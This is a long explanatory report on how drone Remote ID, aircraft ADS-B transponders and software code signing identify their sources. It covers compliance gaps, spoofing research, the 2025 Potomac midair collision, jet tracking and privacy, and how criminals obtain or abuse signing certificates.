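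The most detailed check of register entries comes from Jonathan Rupprecht, a drone lawyer. In December 2025 he took 7,459 registrations of drones by four manufacturers from the FAA's general aircraft register, which includes large crop-spraying drones, and compared the serial numbers with the codes in manufacturers' declarations of compliance. Rupprecht Law reported that about 62% appeared non-compliant. Among 4,630 drones without a matching built-in code, only 18 had a broadcast module's number on the registration. He chose the manufacturers because he deals with them daily, so the sample provides little information about camera drones. He attributes the mismatches to owners assuming the manufacturer has handled compliance and entering the airframe's number. He wants the FAA to refuse the paperwork until the number is right, much as the DVLA will not tax a car without a roadworthiness certificate.

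### What the broadcasts have been good for

The recorded data are useful to safety researchers. ASSURE's sensors recorded the flight path of a drone that hit the Salesforce Tower in Indianapolis, and they detected drones during a temporary flight ban over the city in July 2024. *Analyze Drone Traffic*, ASSURE's follow-on project, found that most flights were low, slow and close to the operator, but that a significant share went above the altitude limits on the FAA's maps of the airspace around airports. Those pilots followed the broadcast rule but exceeded the altitude limit, which suggests that many didn't know the limit or didn't expect anyone to check.

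There is much less evidence that Remote ID helps the police. The FAA does not seem to publish a separate count of penalties for failing to broadcast. *Drone seizures and arrests for flying too close to World Cup events* (Skores, 2026) reports that authorities seized drones and arrested pilots during the 2026 tournament, including a 26-year-old who said he was filming a church in Houston. It is unclear how often Remote ID led officers to the pilot in such cases.

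The largest public test came in late 2024, when people in New Jersey began reporting mysterious drones at night. By 16 December the FBI had received more than 5,000 reports, which produced about 100 leads. Federal agencies concluded the sightings were a mixture of lawful commercial, hobby and police drones, and of aeroplanes, helicopters and stars mistaken for drones. In January 2025 the White House said the FAA had authorised many of the drones for research and other purposes.

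Remote ID did not quickly end the scare, because it can only confirm that an object is a compliant drone. A light in the sky that sends no signal may be a star, an aeroplane, a drone out of range, or a drone whose owner wants to avoid identification. A missing signal is more informative when more owners comply. In December 2024, nine months after enforcement began, it still gave observers very little information, and the federal agencies sent other detection equipment and trained observers to the area.

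### Silent drones and false signals

A pilot can avoid identification without technical skill. Many drones bought before the rule have no transmitter and can still take off. Hobbyists can also build their own drones, which are exempt from the production rules. The rule still requires these pilots to add a module or fly in an identification area, but compliance depends on their honesty.

Disabling a standard drone's transmitter should be harder than disabling a separate module. Part 89 requires a standard drone to test its Remote ID equipment before take-off and to stay on the ground if the equipment doesn't work. Manufacturers must also design the drone to make tampering difficult. A separate module can't keep a drone on the ground, so the drone can still fly if the pilot leaves the module at home or its battery runs out.

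Some drones broadcast identifiers that can't be matched to a registry entry. SkySafe found that 43% of the Parrot drones its sensors heard over 30 days in early 2024 were sending identifiers in an older format based on a French standard. Their owners had probably done nothing dishonest. Broadcast modules can also perform worse than advertised. *Field Evaluation of Remote Identification Broadcast Performance*, a study of commercial modules in flight, found discrepancies between the modules' performance and their manufacturers' specifications.

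False signals are a more serious weakness. Part 89 does not require a drone to authenticate its messages, so a receiver cannot tell whether the drone named in a message sent it. Aircraft position broadcasts have the same weakness. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026) describes attackers who could broadcast data for drones that do not exist. *Remote ID Spoofing-Aware Trajectory Planning for Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2026) addresses the risk of collisions. Many small drones have no sensors that can reliably detect other aircraft, so they might use Remote ID to keep their distance, and a false position could steer one into danger. Both papers describe possible attacks. Public evidence of criminals using false Remote ID signals is scarce, perhaps because switching the signal off is easier.

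Digital signatures are the obvious remedy, but small drones have little computing power. *TBRD* (2025) measured 1.2 seconds to sign a message, which is too slow for a drone that must broadcast every second. It proposes a design that uses a method called TESLA instead. Before the flight, the pilot's phone generates a chain of secret keys, and a service supplier publishes a value that lets anyone recognise keys from that chain. The drone attaches to each message a short code computed with a key it has not yet released. Shortly afterwards it broadcasts the key, and receivers check both the key and the code. They reject codes that arrive after the key's release, so a forger cannot use the released key to fake messages.

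This cut the time to about 10 milliseconds and halved the extra data compared with signatures. In a simulation of four drones flying together, it also countered forged and replayed messages that would otherwise have disrupted the flight. It proves who sent a message, but not that the position in it is true. *RSS-Based Verification of Drone Remote ID Position Claims with Unknown Transmit Power* (2026) compares the claimed position with the strength of the received signal, which weakens with distance. This is difficult because the receiver doesn't know how powerful the transmitter is.

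### The pilot's location

The FAA keeps drone owners' names out of public view, but it requires drones to broadcast the operator's location to anyone within range. ASSURE found many flights concentrated in residential neighbourhoods. When pilots take off from their back gardens, the broadcast reveals where they live, even with a session ID.

Pilots have worried that hostile neighbours or thieves would use the signal to find them. Well-documented cases are hard to find, though people do confront drone pilots, and a victim may never learn how the attacker located them. The clearest warning comes from the war in Ukraine, where the government complained in 2022 that Russian troops were using AeroScope, a receiver DJI sold for its own earlier identification signal, against Ukrainian drone users. Some researchers propose encrypting the pilot's location so that only authorised receivers can read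 it, as in SNELL, a design included in the survey of drone security. This would protect pilots from strangers, but members of the public could no longer use a phone to find whoever is flying a drone over their garden.

Tyler Brennan, a drone user, and the retailer RaceDayQuads challenged the rule in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Their lawyer, Jonathan Rupprecht, argued among other things that the rule was arbitrary and that it violated the Fourth Amendment because it amounted to a search without a warrant, including a search of the area around a pilot's home. The judges unanimously rejected both claims in *Tyler Brennan v. Stephen Dickson* in July 2022.

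The court reasoned that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in the location of a drone they are flying, as the law firm Wiley explained in *D.C. Circuit Upholds Drone Remote ID Rule*. Because Brennan sued before the FAA had enforced the rule against anyone, the court treated the case as a facial challenge, which required him to show that the rule would be unconstitutional in all circumstances, not just in a few troubling examples.

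This leaves room for a pilot to challenge a particular use of the data. The court did not have to decide, for instance, whether police may store months of broadcasts and reconstruct one person's movements without a warrant. That was mostly hypothetical in 2022, but sensor networks now log flights at dozens of places, and local police are gaining access to the names. The Supreme Court's 2026 decision in *Chatrie*, on phone location histories, would presumably help such a pilot. The government could answer that a company holds a phone's location history, whereas a drone broadcasts its position openly to everyone nearby.

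## Continuous tracking: aircraft transponders

Early radar showed a controller where an aircraft was but not which aircraft it was. Transponders, radios that reply automatically to queries from ground radar, solved this problem. The reply contains a four-digit code that the controller has assigned for the flight, plus the altitude. In a newer version, Mode S, the transponder also sends a 24-bit address that belongs to the aircraft itself, so the radar can query one aircraft at a time.

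Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast (ADS-B) transmits without waiting for a query. The aircraft finds its position by GPS and broadcasts it at least once a second, along with its address, altitude and speed. ADS-B Out sends these reports, and ADS-B In receives them so that pilots can see nearby traffic on a built-in display or a tablet.

The 24 bits allow about 16.8 million addresses, and each country has its own block. In the United States a fixed formula links the address to the registration number painted on the aircraft, so anyone can convert one into the other. The FAA's aircraft register, unlike its drone register, is open to the public. Anyone with a receiver could therefore use a radio signal to find an owner's name and postal address in about a minute.

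The registered name may not be very informative. GAO reported in 2020 that the FAA generally accepted what owners said about themselves without checking it. Many aircraft are also registered to trustees or shell companies, much like the Montana cars.

### Why pilots leave it on

Since 1 January 2020 the FAA has required ADS-B Out in most controlled airspace, including the airspace around the busiest airports and nearly everything above 10,000 feet. Pilots without it can still fly low over open country. The rule has exceptions for balloons, gliders and other aircraft built without electrical systems. Aircraft equipped with ADS-B Out must transmit at all times, even where the equipment is optional.

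Pilots also benefit from taking part. The collision avoidance system on airliners, TCAS, queries the transponders of nearby aircraft, so it cannot detect one that does not reply. Ground stations send the positions of other aircraft to pilots who have ADS-B In, along with free weather reports on one of the two ADS-B frequencies. The FAA aims the traffic service at aircraft that transmit, so a pilot who only listens gets an incomplete picture. For a while the FAA also paid owners of small aircraft a $500 rebate towards the equipment. Drone pilots get much less in return for broadcasting.

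### What it achieved

The best evidence of a safety benefit is for ADS-B In, which the FAA does not require. In an FAA trial in south-west Alaska, the accident rate of equipped aircraft fell by 47% between 2000 and 2004, though their new displays also warned of terrain. In 2019 Howell and King, of the consultancy Regulus Group, compared small aircraft with and without ADS-B In and found 53% fewer accidents and 89% fewer fatal ones among those with it. Owners who pay for safety equipment are probably more careful in other ways, which may explain some of the difference. Neither study measured the effect of the 2020 mandate.

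Ground stations that receive ADS-B signals are smaller than radars and can stand where a radar cannot, such as on oil platforms in the Gulf of Mexico, where helicopters used to fly outside radar coverage. Since 2019, satellites have also picked up the signals over the North Atlantic, and controllers there have cut the spacing between some aircraft on the same track from 40 nautical miles to 14. American Airlines, which has fitted ADS-B In to more than 300 Airbus A321s, reported smoother arrivals in two trials with the FAA.

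### Uses nobody planned

ADS-B messages are not encrypted, and a hobbyist can build a receiver from a small computer and a USB television tuner that costs about $30. Volunteers around the world send what they receive to websites such as Flightradar24 and ADS-B Exchange, which display and store it. Somebody is therefore almost certain to record the address of an airliner cruising over a populated country, but a small drone's identifier may go unrecorded.

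Journalists have used these archives to find surveillance aircraft that could not be identified from the register alone. In 2015 the Associated Press traced at least 50 such aircraft to the FBI, which had registered them to 13 fictitious companies. The aircraft stood out because they circled over cities in a way that ordinary flights don't. BuzzFeed News later trained a program on the flight patterns of known government surveillance aircraft and used it to find others.

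Investors use transponder data to track company jets. In April 2019 the research firm Gordon Haskett told clients that a jet belonging to Occidental Petroleum had been in Omaha, where Warren Buffett's company is based. Two days later Buffett announced a $10 billion investment in Occidental. Human rights groups use the same data to count deportation flights. Transponder messages also include a measure of how reliable the aircraft's position is, which volunteers use to map GPS jamming.

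### Switching off and exemptions

A pilot can usually switch off a transponder from the cockpit. When the transponder of Malaysia Airlines flight 370 stopped replying in March 2014, civilian controllers lost track of the aircraft. Only military radar recorded its turn back across Malaysia, because that radar detects reflections and does not need a reply from the transponder.

Governments have mostly relied on exemptions to keep sensitive flights from being tracked. Their concern is reasonable, since an enemy can learn as much from the broadcasts as a hobbyist can. GAO warned in 2018 that the Pentagon and the FAA had not dealt with the risk to military aircraft. The FAA changed its rule in 2019 so that aircraft on sensitive government missions could stop transmitting. An Army memo of August 2024, reported by Insurance Journal (2025), applied the exemption to missions that could include carrying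 a senior leader.

The Army flew with ADS-B off much more widely around Washington. The Senate Commerce Committee's *The DOD helicopter involved in January's fatal DCA accident* quotes the Pentagon as telling a member of Congress that two units flew "100 percent of their missions with the ADS-B off" in the capital region. Senator Maria Cantwell had reports of aircraft flying without it for funeral flyovers and a recruiting event. The Pentagon's figure may be slightly high, because AIN (2025) reported that an Army battalion in one of those units had ADS-B Out on for about 20% of its Black Hawk flights.

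### The collision near Reagan airport

On the night of 29 January 2025, one of that battalion's Black Hawks collided with an American Airlines regional jet over the Potomac River, half a mile from Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people on board the two aircraft. The helicopter was on a training flight for one pilot's annual evaluation and was not sending ADS-B Out.

The NTSB's final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), gives two reasons why the Army helicopter was not broadcasting its position through ADS-B Out. Brigade procedures told crews not to use it on sensitive missions, a category that included training on mission routes. The equipment was also set up wrongly, so it would not have worked even if the crew had turned it on. The FAA had received no ADS-B data from this helicopter in the 730 days before the crash. Seven more of the battalion's 25 helicopters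 had stopped broadcasting during 2023 because of the same wrong setting. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (McKenny, 2026) notes that the Army did not require regular checks and was unaware of the fault. Because the unit usually flew with ADS-B Out off, it had little chance of noticing the problem.

However, the missing broadcast did not cause the collision. The NTSB concluded that ADS-B Out would not have helped the jet's crew, because the jet had no ADS-B In, or improved the controller's information. It attributed the accident mainly to the FAA, which had placed a helicopter route close to a runway's approach path and failed to review it, and to an air traffic system that relied too much on pilots seeing and avoiding each other. The helicopter crew also failed to identify the jet and flew above the route's maximum altitude, partly because the Army had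 not warned its pilots about altimeter errors.

ADS-B In would probably have made more difference. The jet's TCAS announced "Traffic, traffic" 19 seconds before the collision, without giving a direction. In the NTSB's simulation, an ADS-B In display would have first warned the jet's crew 59 seconds before the collision and shown the helicopter's direction and distance. The display would have worked even though the helicopter was not broadcasting its position, because the helicopter was answering Mode S queries from radar, and ground stations send radar positions to aircraft with ADS-B In. The helicopter crew's tablets could have warned them 48 seconds before impact, but pilots in the unit did not watch their tablets when flying low on these routes, and their helmets could not play the tablets' warning sound.

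The flight was publicly visible even with ADS-B Out left off. Once the helicopter began answering Mode S queries, several stations could receive each reply and calculate the helicopter's position from the small differences in arrival time, a method called multilateration. Its track appeared in public databases while the crew were still flying.

Investigators also found 85 occasions in the data between October 2021 and December 2024 when a helicopter and an airliner near the airport came within 1,500 feet of each other horizontally and 200 feet vertically. The FAA had this information but did not act on the warning.

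### Where the legislation stands

After the accident, the FAA required all aircraft in the controlled airspace around Reagan airport to use ADS-B Out, according to FLYING Magazine's *FAA Announces ADS-B Out Requirement for Reagan Airport*. In December 2025 the Senate unanimously passed the ROTOR Act, which would require ADS-B In and restrict the military exemption. The Pentagon then withdrew its support, and the bill failed in the House with 264 votes in favor and 133 against, according to Keen's *U.S. House Rejects ROTOR Act after Pentagon Withdraws Support*. It was one vote short of the two-thirds majority it needed. In April 2026 the House passed its own bill, the ALERT Act, by 396 to 10, according to DLA Piper's *The ROTOR Act and the ALERT Act* (2026).

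Leaders of the committees in both chambers announced a compromise on 7 December 2026. Aircraft that must already have ADS-B Out would need ADS-B In by the end of 2031 (Walsh, 2026, *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements*). Larger aircraft would need a built-in system, while some others could use portable receivers (Daleo, 2026, *Congress Strikes Deal on ADS-B Legislation*).

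The compromise would keep an exemption for special missions but end it for routine flights, the transport of other federal officials, and proficiency flights such as the one that crashed into the Potomac. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026), agencies using the exemption would also face annual compliance reviews, and GAO would compare its use before and after the change.

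Neither chamber had voted on the compromise when its sponsors announced it. They expected to attach it to a large year-end package, most likely a government funding bill, according to ABC News' *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms* (2026).

### Why nobody signs the messages

An ADS-B message on the frequency that airliners use is 112 bits long. The address takes up 24 of them, and the content, such as position or speed, takes up 56. Another 24 are a checksum, which catches transmission errors but, like the check digit in a VIN, doesn't stop a forger.

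In 2012 the security researchers Andrei Costin and Aurélien Francillon showed at the Black Hat conference that an attacker with a cheap software-controlled radio could transmit messages for aircraft that do not exist. The following year, Schäfer, Lenders and Martinovic tested such attacks in a laboratory, including one that alters the apparent path of a real aircraft. Confirmed attacks of this kind on working air traffic control are hard to find, but states may have used false addresses. In September 2020 a Beijing think tank claimed that an American reconnaissance aircraft had flown near China under a Malaysian aircraft's address.

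A common type of digital signature is 512 bits long, about nine times the space for content in a broadcast message. Longer messages would crowd a frequency that radar replies and TCAS already share. Aviation authorities would also have to agree on who issues keys to aircraft from every country, and airlines would have to refit aircraft that fly for decades. In its 2010 rule, the FAA rejected encryption because it would limit international use of the system. The agency instead compares the broadcasts with radar and multilateration.

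ACAS X, the next generation of collision avoidance equipment, similarly checks another aircraft's broadcast position by querying its transponder, and ignores the broadcast if the two don't match. The NTSB points out that the simpler ADS-B alerts designed for light aircraft have no such protection.

Comparing signals in this way can confirm an aircraft's broadcast position but not its address. The Black Hawk's transponder had sometimes switched between its own address and a wrong one since at least October 2023. A signature also would not help if the GPS signal were false, which has become a common problem near war zones.

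### Following private jets

In 2020 Jack Sweeney, a teenager in Florida, started a Twitter account called ElonJet that automatically posted the movements of Elon Musk's private jet. Musk offered him $5,000 to close it, and Sweeney asked for $50,000. After buying Twitter, Musk said he would leave the account up, but in December 2022 the company suspended it and banned posts that gave someone's live location. Musk said that a stalker had followed a car carrying his young son. The Washington Post reported that the incident happened 23 hours after ElonJet's last post on the jet's location, and 26 miles from the airport. Meta suspended Sweeney's accounts on Instagram and Threads in 2024. He kept posting elsewhere, since the data came from receivers that the platforms didn't control.

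The FAA offers aircraft owners two kinds of privacy protection. Under the first, Limiting Aircraft Data Displayed (LADD), an owner can ask the FAA to leave an aircraft out of the data it supplies to tracking websites, or to have those websites hide it from the public. The websites agree to hide listed aircraft as a condition of getting the data. ADS-B Exchange collects data from volunteers' receivers and doesn't need the FAA's, so it shows the listed aircraft anyway. It also has a filter that displays only aircraft on the list, which makes them easy to find.

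The second, the Privacy ICAO Address programme, gives an aircraft a temporary address that does not match its registration number. It covers only flights in American airspace, and the owner has to apply for each new address and have it programmed into the transponder. When Musk's jet started using the programme, Sweeney kept tracking it, though it took a little more work.

Temporary addresses are easy to defeat because few owners use them. If five jets of the same model regularly use an airport and one appears under an unfamiliar address, an observer can tell which jet it is when the other four are broadcasting their usual addresses that day. The jet keeps the new address for weeks, so identifying it once is enough to follow every flight until the next change. Photographs can also identify the jet, because the registration number is still on the aircraft. Researchers have found that other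 radio messages from aircraft can reveal their positions too.

Some light aircraft use a second type of ADS-B transmitter that can send a random address when the pilot is flying by sight and not receiving air traffic services. The random address is closer to the session ID that the FAA planned for drones. Jets cannot rely on this option because the FAA does not permit that type of transmitter above 18,000 feet.

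Section 803 of the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024 requires the FAA to let private aircraft owners ask it to withhold their names, addresses and other personal details in the aircraft register from public view. The FAA began taking requests online in March 2025. This makes it harder to identify the owner of an unfamiliar aircraft, but it does little for owners who are already well known, because people have copies of the old register and an aircraft's transponder address stays the same.

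A permanent address links all of an aircraft's broadcasts, as a number plate links camera scans of a car. One sighting that connects a jet to its owner, such as a photograph of the owner on the steps, also links the owner to the jet's earlier flights in the archive. The FAA can change its rules for future flights, but it cannot recall data that thousands of people have already collected. It wrote the mandate mainly for controllers and pilots, who need to know where an aircraft is now and have no use for a record of where it was three years ago. Nothing in the design limits how long anyone else can keep such a record.

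### Landing fees

More than 100 American airports have signed up to PlanePass, a billing service that uses ADS-B data, among other sources, to identify aircraft and invoice their operators, according to AIN's *Airports Using ADS-B Tracking To Assess Aircraft Fees Still Draws Ire* (2026). The pilots' association AOPA objects that the government promised pilots it would use ADS-B only for safety and efficient use of airspace. Florida, Montana and Louisiana have restricted ADS-B billing. Louisiana's law, which took effect on 1 August 2026, protects private flights in aircraft under 12,500 pounds and sets fines of up to $500 per violation. *Louisiana Governor Signs Ban on ADS-B Billing* (Ryan, 2026) reports that FAA head Bryan Bedford told senators his agency disapproves of using the data to collect revenue.

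The House's ALERT Act would have banned such billing nationwide unless the owner or operator agreed. The Senate's bill had no such clause, and it is unclear whether the December compromise includes one.

Airports reply, fairly, that pilots already owe these fees and that the data only help to collect them, but a pilot deciding whether to leave the equipment on may care more about the invoice. Ryan (2026), in *Airports Object To ADS-B Landing Fee Limits In Safety Bill*, reported that the head of the airport executives' association told senators some pilots had threatened to switch off ADS-B to avoid paying. He meant this as a criticism of the pilots, but it is also an argument against using ADS-B for billing, because each pilot who switches it off makes other pilots' traffic displays less complete.

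## Proof of origin: code signing

A program file, unlike an aircraft's 112-bit message, has room for a digital signature, and software publishers have signed their programs since the 1990s. The signature stays with the file as long as somebody keeps a copy, whereas a website checks the signature on an AI agent's web request only once. A certificate authority may therefore have to answer questions about a code-signing certificate twenty years after issuing it.

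### From the publisher to the user

Suppose a two-person company wants to sell an invoicing program for Windows. It applies for a code-signing certificate from one of the authorities that Windows trusts. Kim, Kwon and Dumitras (2017) counted 14 such authorities in *Certified Malware*. The authority checks that the company exists, often by looking it up in official registers and commercial databases. An "extended validation" certificate requires stricter checks. DigiCert, one of the largest authorities, charges $539 for a standard one-year certificate.

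The company's signing tool then computes a hash of the program, a short number that changes if anyone alters even one byte of the file. The tool signs the hash with the company's secret key and sends it to a time-stamping authority, which adds the current time and signs the result. The company ships the signature, certificate and timestamp with the program.

Certificates expire after a few years at most, but customers may run a program for ten. The timestamp proves that the company signed the file while the certificate was valid, so Windows keeps accepting the signature after the certificate expires.

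When a customer runs the file, Windows recomputes the hash and compares it with the signed one. It follows the chain of certificates from the company's up to a root certificate already on the computer, and tries to check whether the authority has revoked any of them. If these checks pass and the program asks for administrator rights, Windows shows the company's name in the permission box. If the signature is missing or invalid, Windows warns about an unknown publisher, but the customer can usually click past the warning. Windows is stricter about drivers, which run in the core of the operating system, and normally refuses to load unsigned ones.

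### Apple as the only authority

Apple issues the certificates for Macs and iPhones, whereas several authorities issue them for Windows. Developers pay Apple $99 a year and prove who they are to receive one. Since 2020, developers distributing Mac programs outside Apple's store have also had to get them "notarised" for macOS to open them by default. They upload each version, and Apple scans it for malware before approving it. If macOS refuses to open a program, users can override this in the system settings. In most countries, iPhone owners can get ordinary apps only from Apple's store.

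A certificate authority for Windows software checks the applicant but usually doesn't see the program, and a rejected applicant can try another authority. Apple sees both the developer and the program, and only Apple can issue certificates that its devices accept by default.

Apple can also withdraw a certificate quickly. In January 2019 it revoked the one that Facebook used for its employees' iPhone apps, because Facebook had also used it to give the public a research app that collected their data. Facebook's internal apps stopped working the same day.

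Apple's scan still misses some malware. In August 2020 the security researchers Peter Dantini and Patrick Wardle found that Apple had notarised Shlayer, a common piece of Mac malware. Apple revoked the certificate, but within days the same campaign was distributing newly notarised copies.

### What a valid signature shows

Signing protects well against tampering. An attacker who takes over a download site can replace the invoicing program but can't sign the replacement as the company. One exception was the Flame malware of 2012, which exploited a weak hash method to pass as a Microsoft update. Microsoft stopped accepting certificates based on that method in 2013, and attackers now mostly target keys and identities.

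The largest study of signed malware, *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), covers 3.2 million signed Windows files that were malicious or unwanted. About 1.3 million were clearly harmful, and roughly four-fifths of those had signatures that Windows could not read or that didn't match the file. Malware makers had often copied the signature from someone else's program, which triggers the same warning as having no signature.

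A copied signature could still help an attacker because other software checked it less carefully. Kim and colleagues added copied signatures to five known pieces of ransomware, making ten new files, and submitted them to dozens of antivirus products. Thirty-four products that had recognised the originals missed at least one of the altered files.

It is much harder to tell how much signing reduces malware overall. Platforms that block unsigned programs usually scan and review them too, so a low infection rate can't be credited to signatures alone. When Google announced in 2025 that it planned to verify Android developers, it said it had found over 50 times more malware in apps from the internet than in its own store. But every Android app already carries a signature, so that gap reflects Google's review and its checks on developers.

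A valid signature shows that somebody with the publisher's key signed exactly this file, not that the program is safe. In 2020 attackers who had broken into the software company SolarWinds inserted a back door into an update before SolarWinds signed it, and about 18,000 customers installed the update. Kim and colleagues traced an older case, the Induc virus, which infected programmers' computers and copied itself into whatever they compiled, so that they signed and shipped it without knowing. The virus turned up on 93,016 machines, only 180 of which belonged to programmers.

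### Stolen keys and false identities

Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, came to light in 2010. The attackers signed its drivers with keys they had stolen from two Taiwanese semiconductor companies, so Windows loaded them as if they came from reputable manufacturers.

Kim and colleagues investigated how common this was among ordinary criminals. They took records from 10.9 million computers running Symantec's antivirus software, removed adware and similar programs, and counted a file as malware only if at least 20 antivirus products flagged it. This strict rule left 189 properly signed pieces of malware and 111 certificates.

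The researchers then inferred how the criminals had obtained each certificate. If it had signed both harmless programs and malware, somebody had probably stolen the key from a real publisher. If it had signed only malware, the criminals had probably applied for it themselves. By this test, 72 certificates were stolen, and authorities had issued 27 to impostors. Most of the impostors had used the identity of a real business or person, including a Korean delivery company that had no reason to publish software. Five of the eight publishers who answered the researchers' emails had not known their certificates were being misused.

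Criminals could also buy certificates rather than steal them. *Issued for Abuse* (Kozák, Gates and colleagues, 2018) studied four leading underground vendors and found that by 2017 buying from such vendors had become the main way for malware authors to get a valid signature. A slide presentation, *Black Market of Code signings certs*, concluded that the vendors seemed to get certificates directly from certificate authorities, probably through shell companies or impersonation.

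The 2026 study suggests that authorities are still easy to deceive. Zhao and colleagues found 11,797 certificates from recognised authorities that had signed malware. They could work out how criminals had obtained the certificates in only a few hundred cases, because authorities rarely publish their reasons for revoking a certificate. Among the cases they could classify, holders with invented identities were most often registered in Russia, Armenia and Vietnam, although Armenia ranks only 85th among countries whose publishers sign harmless software. This is probably because authorities rely on local company records, which are less trustworthy in some countries.

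Industry rules forbid certificate authorities from issuing new certificates to applicants known to have signed malware. Applicants get round this by slightly changing a name, for example by replacing a capital "I" with a lower-case "l" or a space with an invisible character. In one case, the authority Sectigo revoked an attacker's first two certificates, then issued the same attacker 16 more under fake identities. It eventually revoked only about half of those 16.

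### Signatures for hire

Microsoft's Artifact Signing service also signs programs for verified customers, with certificates that last only 72 hours. In Zhao and colleagues' data, which end in 2024, criminals abused Microsoft's certificates much less than its market share would predict.

By May 2025, a group that Microsoft calls Fox Tempest had begun selling signatures from Microsoft's Artifact Signing service. Microsoft's *Exposing Fox Tempest* (2026) describes how customers uploaded malware and got it back with a valid signature. The group advertised on Telegram and charged $5,000 to $9,000, and those who paid more got faster service. Artifact Signing checks identities, so Microsoft thinks the group very likely used stolen identities from the United States and Canada.

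One customer, the ransomware group Vanilla Tempest, had a fake installer for Microsoft Teams signed. It then bought search advertisements that led people looking for Teams to a false download page. The installer opened a back door into the victim's computer, and in some cases the attackers then deployed the Rhysida ransomware.

In May 2026 Microsoft sued, seized the group's website and took hundreds of its virtual machines offline. It has revoked more than 1,000 of the group's certificates. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting Fox Tempest* (2026), the operators had opened hundreds of fraudulent accounts, and they tried to move their customers to another signing service after Microsoft took countermeasures.

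The prices of fraudulent signatures are probably the best evidence that signing hinders criminals. Ransomware groups would hardly pay thousands of dollars for a signature if unsigned malware worked just as well. By comparison, Microsoft notes that another criminal service, which rented out servers, cost as little as $24 a month. A fraudulent signature costs at least nine times as much as a legitimate one-year certificate, but a group that earns millions from ransoms can easily afford it.

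### Choosing a revocation date

When an authority revokes a code-signing certificate, it chooses the date from which the revocation applies. Windows rejects programs signed on or after that date and still accepts programs with earlier timestamps. Suppose an authority issued the invoicing company's certificate on 1 March 2025. The company signed version 1 on 10 April, a thief used its key to sign a virus on 20 June, and the company signed version 2 on 1 August. The authority learned of the theft on 5 September.

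| Revocation applies from | Version 1 (10 April) | Virus (20 June) | Version 2 (1 August) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March, the day of issue | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |
| 20 June, the day of the virus | Accepted | Rejected | Rejected |
| 5 September, the day of discovery | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |

No date gives the right answer for all three files. The second row comes closest, but the authority can choose it only if it knows when the thief first used the key. If another virus signed on 2 June turned up later, its signature would still be valid. The company would also have to sign version 2 again and get the new copy to every customer. A publisher can't replace the certificate on files already on other people's computers the way a website can replace its own. Airlock Digital's *Microsoft's Revocation of Verisign's G5 Root Certificate* raised this problem when Microsoft stopped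 trusting an old root.

In the Stuxnet case, the certificate authority backdated the revocation of one Taiwanese company's certificate to the day the attackers signed the malware. This also invalidated every legitimate program the company had signed after that day.

Kotzias, Matic and colleagues (2015) noticed that malware with a timestamp could still pass Windows' checks after its certificate was revoked. They proposed "hard" revocation, which applies from the day the certificate was issued. This is the obvious choice when the holder was an impostor, because there is no legitimate software to break. It breaks much more when the key was stolen, since most owners keep signing their own programs. Zhao and colleagues found harmless programs signed after the theft for 78% of stolen certificates.

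Certificate authorities used to avoid hard revocation. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2018), in *The Broken Shield*, examined 5,410 revoked certificates and found that 83% had a revocation date later than the issue date. Authorities took an average of 171 days to revoke a certificate after malware signed with it was first detected, and the longest delay was more than four years.

The newer data show more hard revocations, but still many errors. Of 1,354 revoked certificates that had signed timestamped malicious files, certificate authorities had set the revocation date to the day of issue or earlier for 70%. They had set it too late for 24%, which left the signatures on 2,792 malicious files valid.

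Most certificates used to sign malware are never revoked. Certificate authorities had revoked 17.6% of the 11,797 in Zhao and colleagues' study, compared with 24% of the 111 in the 2017 study. The two samples are too different to prove that the revocation rate has fallen, but they give no sign of improvement.

Some certificates can no longer be revoked. A certificate authority signs its list of revoked certificates with a key whose own certificate eventually expires. Some authorities must then destroy the key, after which they can't update the list. Zhao and colleagues call the certificates that can't be revoked as a result "ghost certificates" and found that 39% of the abused, unrevoked certificates in their data met the conditions. One major authority confirmed that this prevented it from revoking a certificate they had reported.

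Even a correct revocation may not reach the user's computer. If Windows can't check whether a certificate has been revoked, it assumes that the certificate is valid, a policy known as soft-fail. Rejecting the certificate instead would stop people from running programs whenever an authority's server went down. Windows also loads some drivers whose certificates have been revoked. Gen Digital's *DirtyMoe code signing certificate* reports that the DirtyMoe malware's developers relied on this when they signed their driver with stolen certificates.

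### Hardware keys and shorter certificates

Certificate authorities have responded mainly by making keys harder to steal. In late 2016 an industry group published minimum requirements under which publishers should keep their keys in secure hardware, such as a USB token that signs files without revealing the key. Authorities would also have to check applicants more carefully and respond to reports of abuse within two days. Microsoft made these binding from February 2017, but when Kim and colleagues read the policies of the ten largest authorities that year, only Certum followed the requirements. Since June 2023 the industry's rules have required hardware storage for all publicly trusted code-signing certificates.

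Nobody seems to have measured how many key thefts tokens have prevented. A token stops a thief from copying the key, but malware on the publisher's computer may still be able to use the token while it is plugged in. Tokens also don't stop impostors who get certificates under a false identity, because they sign with their own keys. Zhao and colleagues found a noticeable rise between 2012 and 2024 in certificates obtained with stolen or invented identities. Criminals may have moved to fraudulent applications as theft became harder, but the data can't show why they changed.

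In March 2026 the maximum validity of a new certificate fell from 39 months to 460 days. This will barely affect criminals who apply for their own certificates. They expect to lose them, so they have little reason to pay for long ones, and 84% of the certificates they obtained this way already lasted only a year, compared with 29% of certificates on harmless software.

Shorter validity makes revocation less disruptive. If a thief misuses a three-year certificate, a hard revocation breaks up to three years of the publisher's releases, but with a 72-hour certificate it breaks at most three days' worth. Fox Tempest shows the limit of this approach, because its operators controlled the verified accounts and could get a new certificate whenever an old one expired. A timestamp also keeps a signed file valid long after the 72 hours are over.

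### Names, fees and volunteers

Anyone with a copy of a signed program can read the publisher's name in the certificate. This is not a problem for companies, but people who publish software alone usually have to show their legal name to every user. The fee is also a bigger burden for volunteers who give their programs away. They can publish for Windows without paying, but their users then see a warning much like the one for malware with a copied signature.

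Sigstore, an open-source project, is a free alternative for developers. It issues a certificate that is valid for ten minutes and tied to an online account, such as an email address, and it records each signature in a public log. Zhao and colleagues recommend such logs because honest publishers could use them to find signatures in their name that they never made. However, a developer who signs with an email address leaves it in the log permanently, and Windows does not treat a Sigstore signature as proof of who published the software.

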